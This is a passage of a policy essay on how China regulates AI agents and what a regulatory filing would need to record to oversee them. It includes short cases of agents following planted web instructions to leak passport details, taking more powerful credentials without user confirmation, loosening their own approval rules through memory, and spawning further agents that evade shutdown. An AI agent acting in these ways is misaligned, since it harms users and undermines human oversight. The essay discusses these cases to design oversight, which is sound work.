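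They also don't list the sensitive sectors. Geopolitechs expects stricter treatment for agents in areas such as finance, healthcare, government services, the courts, transport, energy and public security. This is plausible and partly matches point 3, which supports mandatory standards for healthcare, transport, media and public security. But a sector is a rough guide to risk. An agent that organizes a manager's calendar and one that pays suppliers both do office work, but the second can lose far more money.

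### Do the Opinions bind anyone?

The Agent Opinions do not legally require companies to file an agent. The Opinions contain no effective date, penalties or filing procedure. Some English summaries describe them as enforceable from 15 July 2026, but that is when the Humanlike AI Measures took effect. Xinhua, the state news agency, calls the Opinions "implementation guidelines" in its English report, *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026).

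Translation may have added to the confusion. Chinese policy documents often leave out the subject of a sentence, so a translator has to supply one. Geopolitechs translates a phrase in the opening principles as "efforts shall adhere" to safety and controllability, which sounds like a legal duty. Sinocism translates it as "we will adhere", which sounds like a government describing its plans. Sinocism's version fits the rest of the text better, since many of the points only call on officials to explore, study or encourage something.

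In China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*, the lawyer Wang Xinrui regards the Opinions as a supporting document for the State Council's wider AI policy. He thinks they are aimed at governments, public institutions, state-owned companies and big platforms, which need guidance for pilots, testing and rollout. These organisations often have reasons to follow official policy even if nobody can fine them for ignoring it. A state-owned bank buying an agent might well ask the seller how the agent separates the three classes of decision.

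Before any company has to file an agent under point 11, the authorities would need to issue at least:

- a list of the sensitive sectors, or of the permitted uses within them
- a binding rule on who must file, with which office and by when
- a form for companies to complete, and standards for any tests

None of these appears to have come out for agents in general by early December 2026, even as a draft. In May the three issuing bodies promised supporting policies but gave no timetable.

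Officials may not wait for a rule, though, just as they didn't with generative AI filing. A provincial office reviewing the Guangzhou company's agent could already ask which tools the agent uses and when it asks for permission, and could withhold the filing number until the answers were satisfactory. Outsiders would probably hear about this only from companies or their lawyers.

### The proposed registration platform

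Under point 4, the authorities want to explore platforms where agents would register. This registration is separate from filing, though the two are easy to confuse. Such a platform would manage agents' digital identities, let others search for them and show what they can do. It would also hold information about each agent's developer, deployment, interface protocols and compliance certificates.

The idea is part of an "intelligent internet", in which agents from different companies deal with each other directly. The booking agent might contact a hotel's agent to reserve a room. The hotel's agent would look up the booking agent, find that the Guangzhou company made it and that it can make payments, then decide whether to accept the booking.

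| | Filing with the CAC | Proposed registration platform |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Supervising services | Helping agents to find and identify one another |
| What goes on record | An algorithm or a service | An agent |
| Main users | Officials | Companies and other agents, probably officials too |
| Official testing before use | Yes, for generative AI filing | None mentioned |
| Stage | In use since 2022 | Under study |

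If the platforms worked as described, they would give outsiders some facts that the filing registries leave out, such as whether an agent can pay for things. But developers presumably write the capability declarations themselves, and the Opinions don't specify who would run the platforms, whether registration would be compulsory or how anyone would check the entries. The Opinions also list the idea under measures to develop the industry, not in the part on security, so the planners may have been thinking more about making agents work together than about supervising them.

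### Identity codes for agents

The documents that define these identities are further along. In June 2026, Chinese authorities announced GB/Z 185-2026, a national series of documents on connecting agents. It covers an identity code for each agent, identity management, and standard ways to describe agents, find them, exchange messages and call tools, according to 马 (2026), in *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列8项国家标准正式发布*. 马 reports eight documents, while Cao (2026), in *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard*, reports seven. 马's list names only seven topics, so the eighth document may be missing from the summaries.

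Neither account lists what an identity would record. The Opinions come closest, describing a registration platform that would link an identity to the developer, the agent's declared abilities and its certificates. The code itself might be little more than a number used to look up this information.

Neither Cao nor 马 names a body that issues the codes. Cao reports that state television described a unified framework for all agents, which suggests some central control. If an official body issued codes after checking a company's documents, investigators could trace an agent that stole passport details to a legal entity. But if developers could issue codes to their own agents, a dishonest developer could presumably invent an agent's identity or keep changing it.

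The series is voluntary. GB/Z marks it as a "guiding technical document", which is weaker than a recommended standard such as the national safety standard for generative AI. Companies may still want to use it, because an agent that follows the common format can work with more partners. Huawei, Tsinghua University and the software company Inspur helped write it, and 马 reports that the first pilot users were approved in December 2025. If the biggest platforms began to refuse agents without a code, small developers would need one even if the law didn't require it. App stores have already done much the same with filing numbers.

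### Phones with built-in agents

The standard already has some regulatory force for phones. On 6 November 2026, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology issued a notice on phones, tablets, wearables and similar devices that come with an agent installed. Manufacturers need a network-access licence for these devices, and the ministry has added agents to the licensing tests. Under the notice, agents should carry a unique identity code, with reference to the new national series.

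During testing, the manufacturer must show that the agent works properly with the device. It must also have the fraud risk assessed and the device's fraud protection tested. The ministry wants closer management of permissions and of how agents carry out tasks, according to Xinhua.

The notice also requires a device to stay consistent with the version that received the licence. The manufacturer must report any major change to the ministry and have the device tested as required. Before sending users an upgrade over the internet, the manufacturer must prepare a plan and obtain an expert assessment.

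Suppose a phone assistant that only suggests email replies begins to send them without asking. It is unclear whether the CAC's filing rules would require the company to report this. It looks like a major change under the ministry's notice, although neither the ministry's summary nor Xinhua's report defines that term. As with app store checks, a company might also be able to avoid the rule by changing the model on its own servers without upgrading the phone.

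The notice also covers assistants that open other companies' apps. The ministry wants app developers to declare whether they agree to this, so a food delivery company could refuse to let a phone's assistant place orders in its app. Agent developers must also list compatible device models on a settings page, according to Shanghai Securities News.

The notice covers only part of the market. It doesn't apply to an agent that a bank runs on its own computers, and it wouldn't apply to OpenClaw on a home laptop. Still, it is the best example so far of a Chinese regulator attaching agent tests to a licence that companies already need.

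### Banks and insurers

Financial regulators were drafting their own guidelines for banks and insurance companies in mid-2026, according to *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* (Li, 2026). The draft requirements included approval by a risk control committee for high-risk uses, a ban on using personal information as training data, and "filing of external model deployments" with the CAC.

That last phrase could mean two things, and Li's summary fits both. If an external deployment is one that customers use, the guidelines would mostly repeat the duty to file public services. If it is any model that a bank obtains from an outside supplier, the bank might have to file a system that only its staff use, which the 2023 measures exempt. An agent that helps loan officers decide who gets credit would then come to the CAC's attention for the first time.

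Finance is also one of the sectors where the Agent Opinions promote agents, for example to detect card fraud and money laundering. Bank regulators can probably judge such systems better than the CAC can, since they already know how a bank approves a loan or a payment.

### The Supreme People's Court on liability

Courts deal with agents after something has gone wrong. On 7 September 2026, the Supreme People's Court published an opinion with 24 provisions on disputes involving AI. Zhao explains in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that the opinion is a judicial policy document, which guides courts in applying existing law but creates no new law. It still has considerable practical authority.

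The court made ordinary fault liability the general rule when AI causes harm, unless a law provides otherwise. The person who sues generally has to prove that the defendant was at fault. To judge fault, courts should consider how autonomous, transparent and risky the system is, what the parties did to prevent harm, and how far they could foresee and control the danger. Responsibility falls on the people and companies that develop, provide or use the AI, not on the AI itself.

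Suppose a traveller sues the Guangzhou company because its agent sent passport details to a stranger. The company's defence would be weak if it had known about planted instructions and done nothing, but stronger if it had tested for them and made the agent ask before sharing documents. Either way, the traveller may struggle to prove the claim, because the company holds the logs.

Under the opinion, a developer that denies copyright infringement may have to produce records of its training data and of how its model operates. Zhao mentions no similar provision for an agent's actions. But she expects technical records and safeguards to affect how courts decide liability, which gives companies a reason to keep good logs even where no regulator requires them.

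The court chose fault liability partly to avoid discouraging innovation while the industry is young. Strict liability, under which a company pays even if it was careful, would be easier on victims and push developers harder to prevent accidents. But it might drive small companies out of the market or lead them to offer agents that can do very little.

### Guidelines and the governance framework

TC260, the committee behind the earlier safety standard, has produced advice on agents quickly. On 1 July 2026 it issued security guidelines for organisations that deploy or use agents, and on 29 July it opened a two-week consultation on a further guide, about security when agents interact, according to two Digital Policy Alert entries. Earlier in the year, a major standards body published a 90-page report that mapped 11 threats from agents and proposed eight new standards, according to AI Safety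 in China. Chinese experts have worked on the dangers of agents in some detail, though little of this work is binding.

TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, which reached version 3.0 in September 2026, is broader. The Carnegie Endowment found that version 2.0, from 2025, was not binding but could preview later standards and perhaps regulations. Version 3.0 probably has the same standing, so it doesn't require companies to file agents. For agents, it may matter mainly as a sign of which standards come next. Also in September 2026, Concordia AI reported that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control as a risk, a subject that the 2025 national safety standard had dropped.

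### The industry pacts

The Opinions encourage companies to write rules for themselves, and two groups soon did. In July 2026 the China Internet Association released a pact on how agents collect, process and use personal data. Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance's cloud business Volcengine and 27 other companies were among the first to sign, according to TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026).

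The state research institute CAICT led the second pact, which 20 organisations launched on 4 November. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) lists eight commitments. Some concern safety, such as better defences against attacks and protection of users' data. Others concern growth, such as connecting different companies' agents and getting more factories to use them. The founders agreed to accept oversight from industry associations and the public. Science and Technology Daily reported that the founders include Huawei, Tencent, Alibaba and Douyin, so the pact includes several of the companies whose agents people are most likely to use.

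These promises could spread good habits among large companies, and a pact is easier to revise than a regulation. But neither report mentions a penalty for breaking a promise, or any published check on whether a signatory's agents comply. The public can hardly oversee an agent's development without knowing what the agent can do. The Opinions also propose voluntary credit ratings for agent companies, which could in time mean that breaking a promise does more harm to a company.

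### Laws still in draft

A revision of the 2000 measures on internet information services could create a binding rule for agents. The CAC published a draft in early July 2026 and took comments until 2 August. According to CCTV News, the draft would require providers of internet information services to get approval from the telecoms authority. Providers whose services meet the public-opinion trigger would also have to carry out a security assessment. Serious offenders could be banned from the industry.

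The revised measures would be an administrative regulation, which ranks above the three sets of departmental rules behind the filing system, so the trigger would have a firmer legal basis. Wang Limei, a law professor quoted in the report, said that internet services now include agents and that a common approval requirement would ensure providers have basic security systems. That is one scholar's interpretation, and the provisions in the report don't create a separate filing for agents.

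A general AI law is further off. The State Council's 2026 legislative plan called for faster work on AI legislation, but Zhao noted in September that China had still not enacted a comprehensive law. Several groups of scholars, including one based at Nanjing University, have written their own proposals, and Concordia AI covered more expert drafts in October, but none of these drafts has official force.

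Wang Xinrui expects narrow laws on typical risks to come first, because AI products change quickly. A narrow rule might require an agent to ask before it spends money. Legislators could write such a rule sooner than a complete AI law, and companies would find it easier to follow than a general instruction to keep agents "safe and controllable". The Humanlike AI Measures, also on a narrow subject, took effect seven months after they were released in draft.

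## What would a filing need to record to oversee an agent?

A filing useful for overseeing an agent would have to record what the agent can do, what it may do without asking, and who can stop it. Today's forms mainly cover the content a service produces. The missing fields are those officials would need to identify the agent and whoever is responsible for it, know its tools and permissions, evaluate tests of how it performs whole tasks, notice important changes, trace an incident, and stop or recall the agent.

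### What each task requires

An identifier lets a hotel or bank know that it is dealing with an agent, and perhaps which one. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) proposes attaching identifiers to an agent's important outputs, such as a request to buy a ticket. The identifier could link to an "agent card" listing the agent's tools, permissions and test results, and the people responsible for it.

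Few developers were close to this at the end of 2025. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected public information on 30 widely used agents. Only seven had stable technical details that a website could use to recognise them, and six sent websites the same kind of label as an ordinary Chrome browser. Only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically, so that a website could verify where they came from.

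Officials also need to know who is responsible for each part of the agent. Staufer and colleagues describe many business agents as built jointly by a platform and its customer, neither of which can see everything the other has done. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a registration that ties each agent to an identified legal person and to the documents that define its authority. The Chinese registries publish a single company name, which may not be enough.

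A useful filing would record an agent's tools, what it is permitted to do with them, and which steps need the user's approval. Permissions matter because two agents may both have an email tool, but one can only read messages while the other can also send them. Approval requirements also vary a lot. ChatGPT Agent needed approval for sensitive steps such as checkout, but Perplexity's Comet browser carried on by itself once the user had given it a task.

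Tests have to cover whole tasks because an agent can answer every question properly and still book the wrong flight. Of the 30 agents in the index, only four had safety documents specific to the agent rather than the underlying model, and the developers of 25 had published no internal safety results. Chinese developers published especially little. Only one of the five agents from companies incorporated in China had a public safety framework, although the index would not include anything companies sent to regulators in confidence.

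The number of test runs matters as much as the result. Suppose an agent pays without approval in one booking out of 200. A test of 100 bookings would miss the fault about 61 per cent of the time (0.995 to the power of 100). Five hundred clean bookings would be better evidence, but at the usual 95 per cent confidence level they only rule out failure rates above about 0.6 per cent. An agent handling a million bookings a month could still make about 6,000 unapproved payments a month at that rate.

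The British register offers a starting point for reporting changes. According to Pi and colleagues, its examples of a substantive change include new datasets, a move from pilot to full use, and a change to the wider process in which people use the tool. The last example would cover an agent that no longer asks before paying, even if its model is the same. But each British department decides for itself what is substantive. A filing rule for agents could be firmer and require companies to report any change that lets the agent do more, or do the same things with less approval.

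To trace an incident, investigators need records of what the agent did. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) notes that developers can build agents to record their own activity automatically. In November 2026 the China Academy of Industrial Internet, a state research institute, warned of agents that find and use more powerful credentials without the user's confirmation. Such actions leave no approval record, according to People's Daily Online (2026), yet they can delete data. A log of approvals alone would therefore miss them.

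Finally, someone has to be able to stop the agent. Staufer and colleagues found documented ways to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents. Four autonomous agents, including Alibaba's MobileAgent, had no documented way to do so. On some business platforms, a customer could only stop all of its agents at once, which it might hesitate to do if 50 were working properly and one was not.

### Today's filing for a phone assistant

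Phones with built-in agents are already on sale in China. In late August 2026, the Nubia NaviX Ultra, which has ByteDance's Doubao assistant, became the first to get a network-access licence, and four more models followed a month later, according to Yicai Global's *China Clears Four More AI Agent Smartphones for Network Access* (2026).

Suppose the Guangzhou company from the earlier examples supplies a phone maker with a built-in version of its booking agent. The agent reads the user's calendar and messages, finds flights and hotels, and pays for them. The company might fill in the known fields as follows. All entries are invented.

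| Existing field | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Company | Name, registration number, business licence |
| Responsible person | The head of algorithm security, with proof of employment |
| Algorithm type | Generative AI, service provider |
| Version | 3.0 |
| Description | "Understands travel requests, generates answers and assists with bookings" |
| Sensitive inputs | Identity information: yes. Biometric information: no |
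| Training data | Two open-source text datasets and one set of travel conversations |
| Product function | "Helps users plan and book travel" |
| Access path | Open the assistant and type a request |
| Monthly active users | 2 million |
| Self-assessment | Forbidden content, model security, data security, users' rights |
| Content tests | 92.8% of answers acceptable; 95.3% of forbidden questions refused |
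| Test accounts | One with the moderation layer and one without |

An official with this file could call the company, try the assistant and look for gaps in its blocked keywords. But the entries would not show whether the assistant asks before it pays, how much it can spend or whether it can send the messages it reads, because the company could truthfully file the same entries for a cautious assistant and a reckless one.

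### The missing lines

The next table adds what the company would have to record for the official to do the six tasks.

| New line | Possible entry | How an official could use it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identifier | A code for the product and version, sent with every booking and payment request | Match a hotel's complaint to the assistant |
| 2. Division of responsibility | Guangzhou company: model and instructions. Phone maker: device permissions and updates. Payment company: spending limits | Send an order to the right company |
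| 3. Tools | Calendar, messages, browser, two booking services, one payment service | Notice a tool that is not on the list |
| 4. Permissions | Reads messages but cannot send or delete them. Gives passport details only to a company in a booking the user has approved | Try to make the assistant break these limits |
| 5. Spending | Asks before every payment. At most 3,000 yuan a booking and 6,000 yuan a day | Attempt a payment above each limit |
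| 6. Whole-task tests | 500 bookings: 460 correct, 38 abandoned without payment, 2 on the wrong date. No payment without approval | Repeat a sample of the tests |
| 7. Attack tests | 200 pages with planted instructions. The assistant revealed personal data in 3 cases | Demand a fix, then test with new pages |
| 8. Memory and other agents | Keeps travel preferences for 90 days. Can negotiate with hotels' agents but cannot create agents of its own | Decide whether longer tests are necessary |
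| 9. Changes | Prior notice of a new model, a new tool, a higher limit or a removed approval step | Test the new version before its release |
| 10. Logs and incidents | Keeps pages read, tools used and approvals for 180 days. Reports serious incidents within 24 hours | Ask for the records of one booking |
| 11. Stopping and recall | Staff can halt all payments within 15 minutes, day or night. The phone maker can restore the previous version within a day | Hold a drill |

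The log period in line 10 depends on the task. In 2024 Chan and colleagues noted that Google's "no-logging" option for business customers kept records for 72 hours. Those records would be gone by the time a traveller discovered, six weeks after booking, that the ticket was for the wrong month.

Halting payments, as in line 11, could also leave tasks unfinished. If staff halt all payments while the assistant is halfway through booking a trip, a family may have a hotel in Sanya and no flight there. The company would need a plan for these tasks, such as passing them to human staff.

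Suppose a traveller's passport details reach a fake hotel. Under today's filing, an official could call the responsible person and ask what happened. With the extra lines, the official could use the identifier to find the version, then ask for the log of that booking. If the log contained a planted instruction from a web page but no approved booking with the fake hotel, the assistant would have exceeded the permission in line 4. The official could get the company to block the sharing of passport details that afternoon and leave the rest of the service running.

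### What a register can hold, and what has to be live

A register stores statements about an agent. Some of the six tasks also depend on systems that work while the agent is running.

| Task | Today's filing | What a fuller register could hold | What has to be live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the agent and who answers for it | Partly met: names a company and a service | Product code, division of responsibility | The code attached to each transaction |
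| Know tools and permissions | Unmet: only a broad description of functions | Lists of tools, limits and approval steps | Access controls that enforce the limits |
| Judge tests of whole tasks | Unmet: tests cover content and refusals | Tasks, number of runs, failures | Repeat tests on ordinary accounts |
| Notice important changes | Partly met: ten-day reporting duty, but no definition of a change | A list of changes that need prior notice | Automatic comparison of versions |
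| Trace incidents | Unmet: no incident record in the known forms | Log contents, storage period, past incidents | The activity logs themselves |
| Stop or recall the agent | Partly met: officials can order a service offline | Contacts, time limits, recall plan | A switch that works |

For phones, the industry ministry's November notice improves the first and fourth rows because it covers identity codes and major changes. This information is not added to the CAC's filing, so officials at the ministry and the CAC would have to share it.

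Live monitoring doesn't require storing everything. Chan and colleagues compare it to a filter that deletes harmful messages immediately, which can work without anyone keeping the chat history. A monitor could hold a payment of 5,000 yuan until the user confirmed it, as banks do with suspicious transactions. Monitoring works best for clear rules, because a monitor can easily detect a payment over the limit but may not detect that a hotel is a poor choice for a wheelchair user.

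The European Union's register has a similar gap. It records that certain high-risk AI systems exist and who provides them, but *Law at the Speed of AI* points out that nothing ties a system's conduct in use to its record. The remedy is to have software enforce some of the register's entries. If the payment company's computers reject any payment above 3,000 yuan, the limit in line 5 holds even when the model makes a mistake.

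### Why one description is not enough

A company's accurate description of its assistant could be out of date within days, even if the model stays the same. Copies of the same system can have different tools and behave differently depending on their prompts, which Chan and colleagues give as a reason to look beyond testing before release.

Memory can change how an agent behaves even when the company changes nothing. A user might tell the assistant to stop asking for confirmation on train tickets. If the assistant remembers this and later applies it to flights, it has in effect loosened its own approval rule. The company's tests would probably miss this if they always started with an empty memory.

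The tools an agent uses also change. An airline might redesign its website so that the button for a refundable ticket now adds travel insurance. The assistant would press the same button and buy insurance the user did not want. Neither the Guangzhou company nor the phone maker would have made an update to report.

An agent's range of possible behaviour grows further when it interacts with other agents. A hotel's agent might offer the assistant a discount for paying at once, a situation that never arose in testing. An agent can also create further agents to do parts of a task. According to Chan and colleagues, stopping the first agent may then not be enough, and in 2024 no methods existed for determining when an agent had created another.

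Testing every combination of settings is impractical. If an assistant has ten optional tools and the user can set each one to "off", "ask first" or "allow", there are 3 to the power of 10, or 59,049, possible combinations, even without counting differences in prompts.

Companies would therefore do better to file limits than predictions. The prediction "The assistant chooses suitable flights" depends on the prompt, the memory and the airline's website. The limit "The payment service rejects any booking above 3,000 yuan" can remain true when any of these change. Limits don't cover everything, since an assistant can still buy an unsuitable ticket for 2,900 yuan, but they cap the loss, and an official can check them.

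### The case for an agent template

In 2022 Sheehan and Du argued that the registry gave the CAC a basic picture of the country's important algorithms and "scaffolding" for further demands on companies.

The later history supports them. A system built for recommendation algorithms now has seven self-assessment templates and a separate filing for generative models that includes tests. An eighth template for agents could use the same online accounts, responsible persons and filing numbers, which app stores already check. The dispatch template's section on evaluating decisions would be a natural model for it. The CAC would not have to invent the idea, because the Agent Opinions already foresee filing and testing for agents in sensitive sectors.

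Completing the form could be useful even if officials review it poorly. Pi and colleagues argue that preparing and maintaining records can change how an organisation works. For example, a company that has to record who can halt payments overnight must first assign someone to that shift.

But officials can adapt the filing system to whatever purpose they like. Most of the generative AI requirements concern content, and the CAC could easily write an agent template about which subjects an agent may post on, with little about payments or passports. The system's growth is good evidence that China could add an agent filing quickly, but much weaker evidence that the filing would include the right information.

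### Would companies file anything useful?

Officials already have difficulty verifying the filings they receive, and eleven more lines would give them more to verify. The filing should therefore favor lines that someone outside the company can check. If it states a spending limit of 3,000 yuan, an official with a test account can try to spend 3,001. To make sure that the test account isn't running a special, compliant version of the agent, the official can buy a phone in a shop and try again. Log storage is harder to check from outside, but the official could make a test booking and ask for its log three months later.

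Officials don't need a filing for each copy of an agent, just as they don't inspect the design of every car of the same model. China had 4.95 million active agents in 2026 and could have 197 million by 2030, according to a forecast in TechNode's *China's active AI agents could reach 197 million by 2030, report says* (2026), and nobody could review a filing for each one. The travel assistant would instead have one entry for its 2 million users. Platforms where customers build their own agents could make one filing that lists the most any of those agents can do, and file separately for agents that need more.

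On this basis, the work looks manageable. The authorities accepted 357 generative AI filings and registrations in September and October 2026. If a fifth of them were for agents able to make payments, about 71 agents would need testing from those two months. At five minutes a run, 500 simulated bookings would take about 42 hours of computer time per agent, and software could run many of them at once. People would still have to design the tests and investigate the failures.

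Fast updates would be less of a problem if companies only had to report some of them. Under line 9, the company could fix spelling mistakes and improve its flight search without advance notice, but would have to give notice before removing an approval step. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) suggests that developers also confirm or correct their entries twice a year. For agents, these checks could only supplement advance notice, because a dangerous change made the day after a check could go unnoticed for almost six months.

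A filing that included a hash of the agent's code would make unreported changes easier to detect. A hash is a short string that changes if anyone alters a single character of the code. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) includes one in a sample identity record for a laptop sales adviser. The company could send officials a new hash with each update, but officials couldn't tell from the hash alone whether the company had corrected a comma or deleted an approval step. If the agent runs on the company's servers, officials would also need proof that the hash came from the version customers use.

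The most serious objection is that companies benefit from being vague. The CAC could reverse this incentive by treating the filing as a complete list of what the agent may do, so that a vague entry would restrict the company instead of protecting it. For example, if the company listed no payment tool, the agent would not be allowed to make payments.

Other businesses could help enforce such a list. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes that agents present credentials when they make economically significant transactions and that businesses be required to check them. A business that failed to check might share liability for any harm the agent caused, which would give a payment company, for example, a strong reason to look at the credentials. Unregistered agents might also lose access to the financial system.

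Penalties would have to rise as well. McKernon and colleagues recommend fining developers a percentage of their annual turnover. For a company with a turnover of 1 billion yuan, a 1 per cent fine would be 10 million yuan, a hundred times the highest fine in the 2022 rules.

Making the new lines a condition of launch too early is also risky. McKernon and colleagues advise keeping a registry separate from licensing while methods for testing AI safety are immature. In China, where generative AI filing already works much like a licence, a badly designed agent test could keep good products off the market. Officials could first collect results without a pass mark for whole tasks, then set one after comparing a few hundred agents. Some poor agents would reach the public in the meantime.

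### Small companies and trade secrets

Many of the companies that file are probably small. If the new lines and tests took 30 working days of staff time, they would barely affect Tencent, but they would take up 40 per cent of the 75 working days that a start-up with five employees has in three weeks.

The simplest way to reduce this burden is to require less information about agents that can do less. Chan and colleagues suggest that the amount of information should rise with the risk. A filing for an agent that only reads timetables might need just the first four lines, while one for an agent that spends money would need all eleven. The CAC could also provide a free set of simulated booking sites so that start-ups don't each have to build their own. Without such help, small companies might sell their agents only through big platforms that can handle the paperwork, which would give those platforms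 even more market power.

Trade secrets are easier to protect. Officials need to know that the assistant must ask before paying, but they don't need the full prompt that makes it ask. A hash of the prompt would show whether it had changed without revealing its wording. The details of attack tests should stay confidential, because they could help criminals. But the public could safely see the responsible company, the types of tool, how to stop the agent and the spending limits, which every user can find in the settings anyway.

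### Surveillance and political control

The most serious harm would be to users. If agents come to do much of people's shopping, travel and correspondence, records about agents will also describe the people who use them. Chan and colleagues warn that governments or companies could abuse these records for surveillance, and that an agent's activities may be easier to monitor than a person's because they pass through one company.

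If 10,000 people asked their assistants to book trains to Beijing in the week of a planned protest, police with access to the logs could get a list of them in minutes, including those who were going to visit their grandparents. The messages and calendars the assistants had read might reveal who invited whom. Officials could also use line 11 for political ends, because a switch that stops a faulty agent from making payments could stop agents from helping people to organise a petition.

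These are reasonable fears in China, where filing began out of concern about public opinion and social mobilisation. Sheehan and Du saw the registry as reinforcing the Communist Party's role as the final judge of what counts as a risk. The new identity codes for agents could help to trace fraud, but officials could also use them to track people if they linked each code to a user's real name.

Most lines in the worked filing require no personal data. Officials don't need users' names to learn what the assistant may spend, how often it fails and who can stop it. The identifier in line 1 belongs to the product and version, so it doesn't have to distinguish one traveller from another. The personal data is in the logs, which should stay out of the register.

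Researchers have proposed ways to limit access further. Under the scheme in *How to Count AIs*, a hotel could check an agent's credentials without learning whom the agent works for, though investigators could find out later. *Binding Agent ID* uses a cryptographic check to confirm that a real person or company is behind an agent without revealing which one. Chan and colleagues suggest giving officials summaries where possible, and releasing records about named users only for a compelling reason or with an independent adjudicator's approval.

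These measures protect users from hotels and advertisers better than from the state. An independent adjudicator is useful only if it can refuse the police, and a cryptographic check offers little protection if the authorities hold the key that reveals the user. Collecting less would be safer. The assistant could keep its detailed log on the user's phone, and the user could hand the log over after a bad booking. That would be enough for most complaints about wrong dates and double payments, but investigators would have much more trouble if a user set the agent to defraud other people and then wiped the phone.
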